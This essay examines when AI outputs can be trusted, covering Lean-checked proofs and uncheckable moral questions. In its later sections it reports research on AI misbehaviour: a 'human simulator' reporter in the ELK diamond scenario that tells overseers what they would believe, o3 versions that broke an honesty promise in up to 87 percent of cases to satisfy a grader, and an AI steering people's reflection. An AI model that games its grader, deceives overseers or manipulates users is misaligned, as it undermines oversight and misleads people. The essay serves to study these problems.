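Someone who can check an output directly does not need to know whether its source is reliable. In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which he had found with the help of Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic. The conjecture concerns functions built from polynomials. Roughly, if such a function stretches volumes by the same amount everywhere, it should never send two different points to the same place. Mathematicians measure the stretching with a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* prints Alpöge's function, which turns three numbers x, y and z into three new ones:

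- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). According to Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*, its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, which a reader can confirm with routine algebra. A reader who does both calculations does not need to judge whether Alpöge or Fable is reliable.

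In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A group of outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. But some proofs are too long for any group of people to read.

### The four-colour theorem

According to the four-colour theorem, any map can be coloured with at most four colours so that regions sharing a border have different colours. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published a proof that relied on a computer. They showed that if any map needed five colours, a smallest such map would contain at least one of 1,834 arrangements of regions. Their program then ruled out the arrangements one by one, running continuously for more than a month.

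In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that this had changed the nature of mathematical knowledge. Duede and Davey explain in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) that he thought anyone who accepted the theorem was relying on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs. Only experience can support that premise, because it is about a piece of equipment. Tymoczko accepted that people knew the theorem, but concluded that their knowledge was empirical, meaning based on experience. Philosophers had usually taken mathematical knowledge to be a priori, meaning justified independently of experience.

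Computers do make mistakes. In the 1990s the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered, while calculating with prime numbers, that Intel's Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly. But Detlefsen and Luker replied to Tymoczko that many traditional proofs also depend on the assumption that people calculated correctly, and that this assumption is no more a priori than the claim about programs. They concluded that mathematics had always been partly empirical.

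### How a proof assistant works

Mathematicians no longer have to rely on a program written for one theorem. Georges Gonthier later put the whole proof of the four-colour theorem through a proof assistant, a general program for checking proofs written in a formal language. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that the most popular one among mathematicians is Lean. It works as follows:

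1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, which gives every expression an exact meaning.
2. A person, a search program or an AI system looks for a proof by any method at all.
3. The result is a proof in which every step relies on an axiom, a definition, an earlier step or a rule of logic.
4. A comparatively small program called the kernel tests each step against fixed rules. If a step infers q from p and "if p then q", for example, the kernel confirms that the proof has already established both. A single bad step is enough for it to reject the proof.

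Lecture notes from MIT describe everything outside the kernel as "untrusted search". An AI system might produce a thousand bad proofs for every good one, but a working kernel would reject the bad ones. The system's unreliability would waste time but wouldn't lead anyone to a false belief. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that people can export a proof and check it later, on another machine, with a different checker.

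A test record shows how often a source has been right about similar questions, whereas the kernel checks each proof directly. The check therefore works even if a new theorem is unlike those the AI system has proved before.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, fewer than half of them with Lean code. Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes the company's warning that some results without formal proofs "could have issues". By mid-November the collection had lost three papers, all without Lean code, to a sign error, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog.

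AI has also made formal proofs much easier to produce. Hales's project to formalise a proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's last theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean.

### The polynomial Hirsch conjecture

A polytope is a shape with flat sides, such as a polygon or a cube, in any number of dimensions. Its diameter is the number of edges on the shortest path between the two corners that are farthest apart. Opposite corners of a cube are three edges apart, so its diameter is 3.

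In 1957 Warren Hirsch conjectured that a polytope with n sides in d dimensions has a diameter of at most n − d. A cube has six sides in three dimensions and a diameter of 3, so it exactly meets this limit. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, and *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) describes using a proof assistant to check such a counterexample. But the counterexamples exceeded the limit only slightly, and mathematicians went on to consider the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is that some polynomial in n and d, such as n²d, limits the diameter of every polytope.

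The length of the shortest route between two corners of a polytope matters for the simplex method, a standard way of finding the best solution to problems such as choosing the cheapest diet that provides enough of each nutrient. In its textbook form, the method moves from corner to corner along the polytope's edges, so it can't be fast if even the shortest route is very long.

In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading a public collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, with a Lean proof. The disproof constructs a family of polytopes whose diameters eventually exceed any polynomial bound.

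Nobody could check this result the way one can check Alpöge's function. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports an AI system's estimate that the smallest of these polytopes has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions, a number with about ten billion billion digits. Testing small polytopes would not have helped, since any number of them could stay within a polynomial limit that a larger one exceeds.

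Huiberts, who researches the simplex method, writes "I have not looked at the proof" and says she believes the result because it has a Lean certificate. She does not have to trust OpenAI's model, but she must trust that the kernel works, that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, and that the axioms are true.

### Trusting the kernel

In July 2026 a programming mistake led Lean's kernel to accept an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is about whole numbers. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with the help of AI. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes that the theory behind Lean was not at fault and that his team had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the mistake.

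An independent checker had also accepted the disproof, because of a different mistake in its own code. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case where an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. De Moura still thinks such checkers are worth using. The disproof had to exploit two separate mistakes, and the checker's developers had already corrected theirs in a newer version.

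A careless prover does no harm, then, but a prover that looks for anything the kernel will accept might find the kernel's mistakes. This is a reason to use several kernels and to examine them closely. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a new kernel that AI models wrote under heavy supervision, along with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. The old kernel checked that proof. This is somewhat circular, but it was still a test, because the proof could have failed. The software that runs the new kernel could also have mistakes, so the team made a second version in another programming language.

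The kernel's programmers can say which rules it applies and why those rules never lead from true statements to a false one, much as an engineer can explain why a pocket calculator adds correctly. Nobody can explain the reliability of the AI model that disproved the Hirsch conjecture in this way, but nobody needs to, because the kernel checks the model's proof.

### Trusting the statement and the axioms

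A kernel can correctly approve a proof of the wrong statement. In Buzzard's example, someone tries to state Fermat's last theorem in Lean as the claim that if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would discover this mistake because they couldn't prove the statement.

A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately misstated Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The misstated version requires the sum of two primes minus the even number to equal 0. This may look right, but Lean returns 0 when it subtracts a natural number from a smaller one, so 3 and 3 work for 20 because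 Lean evaluates 6 − 20 as 0. Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the misstated conjecture is true.

Sometimes the Lean code does not state the theorem in the paper. Buzzard counts about 38 such cases among 290 of OpenAI's theorems that came with Lean code. A formal proof may also differ from the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that this happened with OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. If so, Lean has not confirmed the written argument, but the theorem is still true if the Lean code states it correctly.

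Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking its proof, but how much work it takes varies. The Hirsch conjecture is about corners, edges and polynomials, which mathematicians can define fairly briefly. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem about the building blocks of symmetry, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in the AI company Axiom's formalisation. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully.

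Even if the statement is the intended one and the kernel has no errors, a successful check shows only that the statement follows from Lean's axioms and rules. Hales cites work showing that these correspond closely to the usual axioms of set theory, plus further axioms about very large infinite sets. If the axioms were inconsistent, the kernel could work exactly as designed and still accept false statements. The consistency proof for the new kernel doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that set theory is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

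Field's question therefore still applies to the axioms. We can explain why the kernel is right about what follows from them, but a platonist still has to explain why mathematicians chose true axioms. The same difficulty applies to proofs people write by hand, so it gives us no special reason to distrust proofs by AI.

### Duede and Davey on a priori knowledge

Duede and Davey argue that mathematicians can gain a priori knowledge from an AI system that nobody understands. They begin with the philosopher Tyler Burge's reply to Tymoczko, which compares computers with memory. A mathematician halfway through a proof may use a minor result that she remembers proving that morning. She relies on her memory, but her argument has no premise about its reliability. Burge thinks she is entitled to rely on it unless she has a reason for doubt, and that what she learns is still a priori.

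On this view, Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way. It did what they would have done by hand, only faster, and they could in principle say at any moment which case it was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent.

Duede and Davey contrast the computer proof of the four colour theorem with a neural network that has learned to recognise maps that can be coloured with four colours, and has never made a mistake in tests. If the network classified all the theorem's remaining cases as four-colourable, its record would be strong evidence that they were. But Duede and Davey deny that this would give anyone mathematical knowledge, because nobody could say what reasoning had led to the network's output. A supporter of the record view can agree, since that view concerns only whether the belief is justified.

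If an opaque AI system writes out a formal proof, a transparent checker can verify it. Duede and Davey think mathematicians then know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

This argument requires that people have no reason to doubt the checker, but after the Collatz mistake, Lean's users had a reason to doubt it. They could regain their confidence by learning that the developers had corrected the mistake and that other kernels agreed, but that is evidence about computers, which is what Tymoczko said the four-colour theorem rested on. Duede and Davey accept that people need experience to establish that a machine carries out the reasoning, but they hold that this experience is not part of the justification for the theorem. It is hard to separate the experience from the justification.

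A program can also be transparent to one person and not to another. De Moura knows what the kernel does at each step, but many people who believe a theorem because Lean has checked it have never read the kernel's code. Their knowledge may be empirical even if his is a priori. This affects how philosophers should classify their knowledge, but it is not a reason to doubt the theorem.

### Tanswell and Berg's objection

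In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (2025), Tanswell and Berg deny that proofs by language models can ever give properly mathematical justification, however reliable the models become. They point out that mathematicians want more than reliability. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is almost certainly prime, with less risk of error than in an ordinary proof, but mathematicians don't count the result as a proof.

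Tanswell and Berg's main argument is that a language model learns from a finite number of examples, which will always fit many different rules. A model might have learned a rule on which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5, and no amount of past success would exclude this. People also learn from finitely many examples, but Tanswell and Berg say that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely diverge in such ways. Language models, by contrast, already make strange and unpredictable errors.

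They do not think human checking solves the problem. Mathematicians know the kinds of mistakes other mathematicians make, whereas a model's mistakes can be anywhere, and its fluent writing hides them. As mistakes become rarer, people also find it harder to stay alert for them.

They also don't accept formal checking as a solution, because a language model has to translate the proof into Lean first. The model might change the theorem, add an assumption or make the argument circular. If Lean rejects the translation, the original proof could still be right.

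A rejection does show little, but the case against trusting accepted proofs is weaker. Lean's kernel has fixed rules for addition, so it would reject a proof that used 2 + 2 = 5 on line 1,389. A model's odd concepts can make an accepted proof misleading only through the statement and its definitions. If mathematicians write these themselves, or read them carefully, and have Lean list the axioms that the proof uses, they don't have to read millions of lines closely. The objection has more force for the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal definitions are in an AI-generated library.

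Tanswell and Berg also say that acceptance by a proof assistant is at best probabilistic evidence, like the computer's work on the four-colour theorem. But this is an objection to computer checking in general, since it would apply equally to a formal proof that a person wrote. Long traditional proofs are hardly more certain. The original proof of the classification theorem runs to thousands of pages, and Tanswell and Berg report that even mathematicians who worked on it believe it contains many errors, though they expect that experts can fix them.

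Their concern about understanding is more persuasive. A proof can show why a theorem is true as well as that it is true, but 13 million lines of Lean may not show anyone why. People can sometimes work out the reason, as mathematicians did when they explained the unit-distance proof. Huiberts could accept that the polynomial Hirsch conjecture is false before learning why, because mathematicians have exact rules for what counts as a proof. Most questions people ask AI systems have no such rules.

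## AI answers that no person can check

Someone who asks an AI system whether it is wrong to use pigs in medical experiments cannot have Lean check the answer. She cannot look it up, as the testers did with the question-answering machine, or wait to see what happens, as people do with forecasts. Her question is uncheckable, meaning that nobody can at present confirm the answer independently of the source. If the system has done very well on other questions, she may be tempted to reason as follows:

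1. The system is right about 98 percent of the time on questions that people can check.
2. Whatever makes it right about those questions probably works for other questions too.
3. So it is probably right about 98 percent of the time on uncheckable questions.

Any number of tests can support the first step. The second is harder to support because it concerns questions whose answers nobody can check, even in a sample. A clinic, by contrast, can check a sample of photographs from its new camera, and astronomers eventually found ways to check what telescopes showed them in the sky.

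### Two proposals for AI philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog is the pen name of a philosophy blogger who was a visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation. The blogger's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes two ways people might come to trust AI about moral philosophy.

The first proposal comes from Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI. Developers would train several extremely capable AI systems, each with a different "epistemic constitution", or set of principles for reasoning. One system might give great weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple general principles. The developers would test the systems on checkable questions, such as those in mathematics, physical science and forecasting. People would then put philosophical questions to the best-performing system, or combine the answers of the best few.

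A system can lose this contest, whereas Roxanne's bootstrapping with her petrol gauge could not fail. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that the best way to reason about checkable questions may not be the best way to reason about uncheckable ones. Success in science may depend mostly on finding simple theories that fit the data, while success in ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions. If a system starts with the wrong intuitions, careful reasoning could just make its mistakes more consistent.

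Suppose two constitutions differ only in whether an AI should give up a moral principle or a strong intuition about a case when the two conflict. AIs following them would probably make the same weather forecasts and prove the same theorems, so the contest would end in a tie, which is another case of underspecification. The contest could eliminate careless or overconfident reasoners, which is worth doing, but it might not settle the choices that matter most in ethics.

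The second proposal is an "escalating ladder" of graders. Philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, not on whether they reached conclusions the philosophers liked, and developers would use the grades to improve the systems. Once a system was better at philosophy than most philosophers, it would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and the proposal relies on this. Many readers can tell that Derek Parfit's work is very good, for example, though few could match it.

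Bentham's Bulldog is unsure that every generation of AI could grade the next one well. If each independently had a 90 percent chance of doing so, five in a row would succeed only about 59 percent of the time. Another doubt is that equally good reasoning may support different conclusions. If the best possible Kantian is neither better nor worse at philosophy than the best possible utilitarian, systems could keep improving without getting closer to the truth. Bentham's Bulldog would take it as a good sign if several different systems reached the same answers, though their agreement would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same books.

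Bentham's Bulldog gives about a 60 percent chance that the world could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions, and thinks AI would probably at least get closer to them than people do. One reason for this optimism is that people already know things they cannot check, such as that stars still exist after moving beyond the visible universe. Evolution did not select people for this knowledge. They acquired it as a by-product of general intelligence, and AI might do the same. Applied to morality, however, this argument assumes that people have moral knowledge, which Street's argument about evolution calls into question.

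### Why more tests may not help

Two hypotheses could explain why a system scored 98 percent on checkable questions. Its answers may follow the truth (the truth hypothesis), or they may be the ones human checkers would accept (the approval hypothesis). Both predict this score, because checkers nearly always accept the right answer to a checkable question. This example assumes that on uncheckable questions, the system would still be right 98 percent of the time under the truth hypothesis, but only 60 percent of the time under the approval hypothesis, because people's own opinions on these questions are right only 60 percent of the time.

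1. Before any tests, a user thinks the two hypotheses equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1.
2. By Bayes' rule, each result multiplies the odds by the probability of that result on the truth hypothesis, divided by its probability on the approval hypothesis.
3. For a right answer this is 0.98/0.98 = 1, and for a wrong answer it is 0.02/0.02 = 1.
4. The odds are therefore still 1 to 1 after any number of tests.
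5. The accuracy she should expect on uncheckable questions is 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.79.

A million tests would give her excellent evidence that the system is not guessing, and would measure its accuracy on checkable questions very precisely. But the accuracy she should expect on the uncheckable ones would stay at 79 percent. That figure is an average of two possibilities, because the system is right either 98 or 60 percent of the time and she does not know which.

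The accuracy she expects depends on the odds she gave the truth hypothesis before testing. With odds of 9 to 1, she would expect about 94 percent, and with odds of 1 to 9, about 64 percent. To expect 95 percent, she would have to be about 92 percent confident in the truth hypothesis before the first test. As in Littlewood and Strigini's example of the program that must run for a million hours, nearly all the confidence must come from something other than testing.

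An expected accuracy of 79 percent might still be good enough. If her own opinions on these questions are right 60 percent of the time, relying on the system would make her more accurate under the truth hypothesis and no less accurate under the approval hypothesis. This supports the more modest claim that AI could do better than people. But she would risk overconfidence, because under the approval hypothesis the system would repeat her own society's opinions, and its excellent record elsewhere would make them look much better supported than they are.

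### The human simulator

The same difficulty can arise while developers are training a system. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the non-profit Alignment Research Center imagine an AI system that controls a building to protect a diamond. The owners can see the diamond only through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after each action the system might take. Some of these actions are too complicated for the owners to follow, and might end with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a false picture on the screen.

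If the predictor can foresee what a tampered camera will show, it presumably has information about the tampering. The developers therefore add a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple scenes, because those are the only ones in which people can be sure of the right answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training:

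- The direct translator uses the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple scenes, people who watch the video reach the right conclusion, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same training score. If a complicated plan later removes the diamond while the video still shows it in place, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone and the human simulator will report that it is safe. If the people who label the training scenes make mistakes, the human simulator will get the better score because it copies those mistakes.

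Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether training would produce the human simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case. Their example also shows that the difficulty extends beyond ethics. Whether a diamond is on a pedestal is a simple factual question, yet the owners cannot check the answer, only because they lack information.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. A human simulator would not normally need that state, since it could work from the video. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that fit the video. Its answers would then depend on the predictor's state without giving the owners any information about whether the diamond is there.

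### Tests that could separate the hypotheses

A test can favour one hypothesis over the other only if they predict different answers and someone knows which answer is right. Questions that people first got wrong and later settled meet both conditions. In 1980, for example, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, but researchers later showed that a bacterium causes most of them. If a system with only the evidence available in 1980 had suggested an infection, most checkers of the time would have rejected its answer.

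A few of these questions can distinguish the truth hypothesis from the approval hypothesis, even though a million ordinary questions cannot. Suppose the system would answer about 98 percent of them correctly on the truth hypothesis, but only 30 percent on the approval hypothesis. Each right answer then multiplies the odds in favor of the truth hypothesis by 0.98/0.30, or about 3.3. Three right answers in a row would raise those odds from 1 to 1 to about 35 to 1, and the expected accuracy on uncheckable questions from 79 to 97 percent. A wrong answer would divide the odds by 35, canceling all three right answers.

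Good questions of this kind are hard to find. Today's language models were trained on texts stating that bacteria cause ulcers, so researchers would have to train a model only on old texts or use questions that people settled after its training ended. A system might also give the answers that people would accept if they had more evidence. Such a system would pass the ulcer test but could still be wrong on questions where people never get that evidence.

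In ethics, people also disagree about what counts as settling a question. Suppose a model trained only on texts written up to 1700 gave the answer that slavery was wrong. That answer would have anticipated a great change in moral opinion. To call it the discovery of a moral truth, we must also say that the change was an improvement. Almost everyone believes it was, but they can defend that belief only by using moral judgement.

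Other tests assess how a system behaves rather than whether its answers are right. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) propose in the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that trust in AI as a source of knowledge should depend on demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Nobody can directly demonstrate competence on uncheckable questions, so trust would depend more on the other two. For instance, a system might admit uncertainty or point out where its argument is weakest. This helps readers, but human checkers also like it, so a system that had learned to win their approval might do it too.

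Researchers could also try to look inside the system and see what its answers depend on. Or they could train a system with checkers who know less than the researchers do, and see whether it copies the checkers' mistakes.

### Weak teachers and easy questions

Burns and colleagues tried this in 2023, with a small AI model in place of the human checkers. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), they took a model about as capable as GPT-4 and trained it only on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, which is much weaker. The researchers had the correct answers, but the stronger model, the student, never saw them. If it had simply learned to answer as its teacher would, it would have made the same mistakes. Instead, it did better than its teacher and recovered a substantial fraction of the difference in performance between the two. (If a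 teacher scores 60 percent and the student would have scored 90 percent with proper training, a student that scores 75 percent has recovered half the difference.)

This is evidence against a simple version of the approval hypothesis, in which a system that learns from flawed answers must reproduce the flaws. Theorists have offered several explanations for how a student can beat its teacher. The student may represent patterns that the teacher cannot, the training method may discourage it from fitting every detail of the teacher's answers, or the researchers may stop training before it has absorbed the teacher's errors. If the last explanation is right, the student might lose its advantage with more training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* asks whether a student could beat its teacher when none of these explanations applies.

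In the newest theoretical results, how much a student improves on its teacher depends heavily on the conditions. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied very simple neural networks in which a wider network is a stronger one. For one kind of task, and under certain mathematical assumptions, they found that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls to a tenth of what it was, the student's falls to a hundredth. For other tasks, or if training stops at a different point, the student may improve less or not at all.

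*Trust Functions* (2026) points out that models trained on weak teachers' answers also tend to do worse than models trained on correct answers, and that teachers' confident mistakes can do far more damage when new cases differ from those in training. It therefore treats the task as finding out which of the teacher's answers to believe. The finding about confident mistakes is discouraging for moral philosophy, where people are often confidently wrong and new questions may differ from old ones in many ways.

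These experiments may also be too favourable because GPT-2's mistakes may be hard for a strong model to imitate. Its training data probably contains little that resembles them. Human mistakes are common in the books and websites that language models learn from, so a model would much more easily learn to predict what a person would wrongly believe.

In related work, researchers train models on easy questions and test them on hard ones. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) describes conflicting findings. Some researchers found that training on easy questions worked almost as well as training on hard ones, even when the test was hard. Others found that hard questions made better training material, and in one case that easy ones hardly helped. The findings conflict partly because many of these experiments sorted questions only into "easy" and "hard". The paper instead estimates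 each question's difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models.

Even a clear result would not settle whether AI answers can be trusted when no person can check them, because researchers can only test with hard questions whose answers they know. An advanced physics problem is harder than a simple one, but someone can check the answers to both. The question about pigs may not be a harder version of anything in the training set.

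### Models that follow the grader

In reinforcement learning, developers strengthen whatever behaviour earns high scores from a grader, which is often another program. A model trained this way might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

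Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. In one set, the grader likes one style of code and users like the opposite style. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set and then gave both copies the same tasks. If each copy writes code in the style that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader and not the users. The researchers tested the method on models they had deliberately trained to please a particular party, and it identified the right party.

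The researchers used documents rather than an instruction in the prompt because a model may recognise such an instruction as a test. In one example, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

The most striking results came from a task that a model can finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The researchers tested two versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a training run without any safety training.

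| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40 percent | 24 percent |
| Later in training | 87 percent | 9 percent |

The documents made a difference of 16 percentage points for the earlier version and 78 for the later one. According to the documents in both conditions, OpenAI's leaders wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the later version mostly favored what the grader rewarded over what its developers wanted. It also did so more often on coding style, on average across 14 sets of coding tasks.

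Højmark and colleagues say that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested. OpenAI had not released the versions of o3 they used, and the grader was a program, not a person. The experiment therefore does not show that the approval hypothesis is true of any system people use. But it shows that ordinary training can produce something similar, so the even odds in the calculation above are not absurdly pessimistic. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model of this kind may behave badly where there is no grader or the grader is easy to fool, and uncheckable questions are an example of this.

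The method is more encouraging because it does not require anyone to know the right answer. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders favour utilitarian answers and human users favour Kantian ones, and another copy on the reverse. If the model's answers about pigs changed with the graders' supposed preferences, nobody should treat those answers as a guide to the truth. If they didn't change, they might still be wrong, but it would be less likely that the model was matching its answers to what graders favour.

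### Judging research without a test

The escalating ladder needs AI systems that can recognise good work when no experiment or proof settles the matter. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*) tested this ability by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. The reference answers came from experienced safety researchers, who scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were strongly confident and the scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the reference answers 77 percent of the time.

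The highest-scoring model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Someone guessing at random would do that well about 4 percent of the time, and the best of several random guessers would do so more often. Chance could explain almost all the models' scores. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near 50 percent, although both were among the best models at tasks with checkable results.

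These results are tentative, because with so few pairs a model's score could easily be ten points too high or too low. Fable 5 also did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals addressed different research questions. One reader of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

A high score would not have separated the truth hypothesis from the approval hypothesis, because the answer key records what experts prefer, and a perfect imitator of the experts would get full marks. The low scores are more informative, because they show that the models could not predict what experts would approve of and, if the experts' preferences are a fair guide to quality, could not recognise good proposals either. These models do very well on checkable questions and poorly on questions of judgement, a combination that is unlikely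 according to the second step of the inference.

A model's judgements can also depend heavily on how people ask for them. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B recognised every proposal that experts considered sound, but only 5.4 percent of the unsound ones. With a prompt that told it to be more critical, it recognised 55.6 percent of the unsound proposals, but only 74.4 percent of the sound ones. Anyone using such a model as a grader would have to decide how critical it should be, and to decide well they would already need to know which proposals were sound.

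### Philosophy that people would endorse

The truth hypothesis, as described so far, requires moral questions to have true answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, doubts that they always have such answers. He uses the question about pigs as an example, where there may be no single correct way to extend people's existing moral ideas. People may still care a lot about which way an AI system extends them, because some ways would develop their own thinking naturally and others would seem alien.

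Carlsmith therefore wants AI to do what he calls human-like philosophy, the kind people would endorse on reflection. By this standard, a system is reliable about ethics if it tends to give answers people would endorse after reflecting well, whether or not those answers are true in some further sense.

This makes Field's demand easier to meet, because it is much less puzzling how a system could pick up the way people reason from human writing than how it could get in touch with moral facts that cause nothing. It also brings the truth and approval hypotheses closer together, but they remain different. People who now accept eating meat might reject it after more thought, so a system that told them what they already accept could be unreliable. Nobody can check the answers directly, because the reflection hasn't happened. People might also reach different conclusions on reflection, in which case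 a system could be reliable by one group's standard and unreliable by another's.

Carlsmith separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, since a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at this. He thinks it will be harder to make sure they use it. A system might know what people would conclude on reflection and still reason differently.

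Carlsmith also explains why philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects without quick tests. Nobody can yet check a prediction about what AI will be like in ten years, but people can score a forecaster's predictions about next month and use the results as a guide. Ethics has no such short-term results. People can observe that opinion has moved towards a new consensus, but this doesn't show that the consensus is right. He suggests using good examples of human philosophical reasoning, having people evaluate arguments they could not have written, and running experiments to see where AI systems end up when they reflect on their own views.

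An AI system could also influence the reflection that is supposed to be the standard. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a system can predict how people's answer to a question will change depending on how it explains the question. It could then steer people toward the considered views it predicted they would hold. The standard has to exclude manipulation, but Carlsmith thinks philosophers have a poor understanding of where manipulation begins, and superhuman systems will face cases that people cannot follow.

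He does not conclude that people must solve philosophy before they can use advanced AI safely. The most dangerous things a system could do, such as killing people or lying about its motives, are easy to recognise as bad. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time, and can often correct their mistakes later.

### Arguments by AI

A philosophical answer usually comes with an argument, so a reader can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, even if nobody can confirm all the premises independently. One might think that if the argument is good, it does not matter whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

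In July 2026 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argued that philosophy journals should reject papers written by AI. Daily Nous quotes his reasoning in *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*. He says readers don't have time to examine every detail, so they need "evidence about evidence", meaning signs of whether an argument is worth taking seriously. An expert's authorship is such a sign, because experts choose their words with a sensitivity they may not be aware of. Schwitzgebel thinks the same text would deserve less attention if it came from a language model, even if a philosopher had read it and agreed, because people agree too easily with sentences that are already on the page.

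Some philosophers who replied on Daily Nous were not convinced. Dale Miller suggested that once a leading journal has published a paper, it matters much less who wrote it. Another reader answered that published papers vary so much in quality that the author's name is still useful. Matthew Braham suggested that an AI's solution to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be worth reading. But mathematicians can check a proof no matter who produces it, so they need less evidence about its author.

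A commenter using the name Meme described what it is like to lack that evidence. When a passage by a human philosopher was hard to follow, Meme used to assume that it made sense and was worth the effort. Meme had no such confidence in a difficult passage by Anthropic's Claude.

Schwitzgebel's argument depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models. This claim is about the quality of their work, so it could stop being true. A sceptical reader might change her mind if AI systems built up a good enough record in philosophy. But that record would consist largely of human readers' judgements, so a system that had learned to write what philosophers accept would have an excellent record whether or not its conclusions were right.

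## What would explain an AI system's reliability

If an AI system could earn a good record in philosophy just by pleasing readers, someone who wants to rely on its philosophical answers needs more than that record, and an explanation of why the system is reliable might provide it. For example, an engineer who understands a pocket calculator can explain why it will be right about sums nobody has tried and predict that it will fail on numbers too long for its display.

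Researchers are looking for several kinds of explanation for an AI system's reliability. They might describe how training favours true outputs, find the mechanism inside the network that produces them, or prove a theorem about how the network will perform on new cases. They might also argue that the system cannot fail in the way people fear.

### What training selects for

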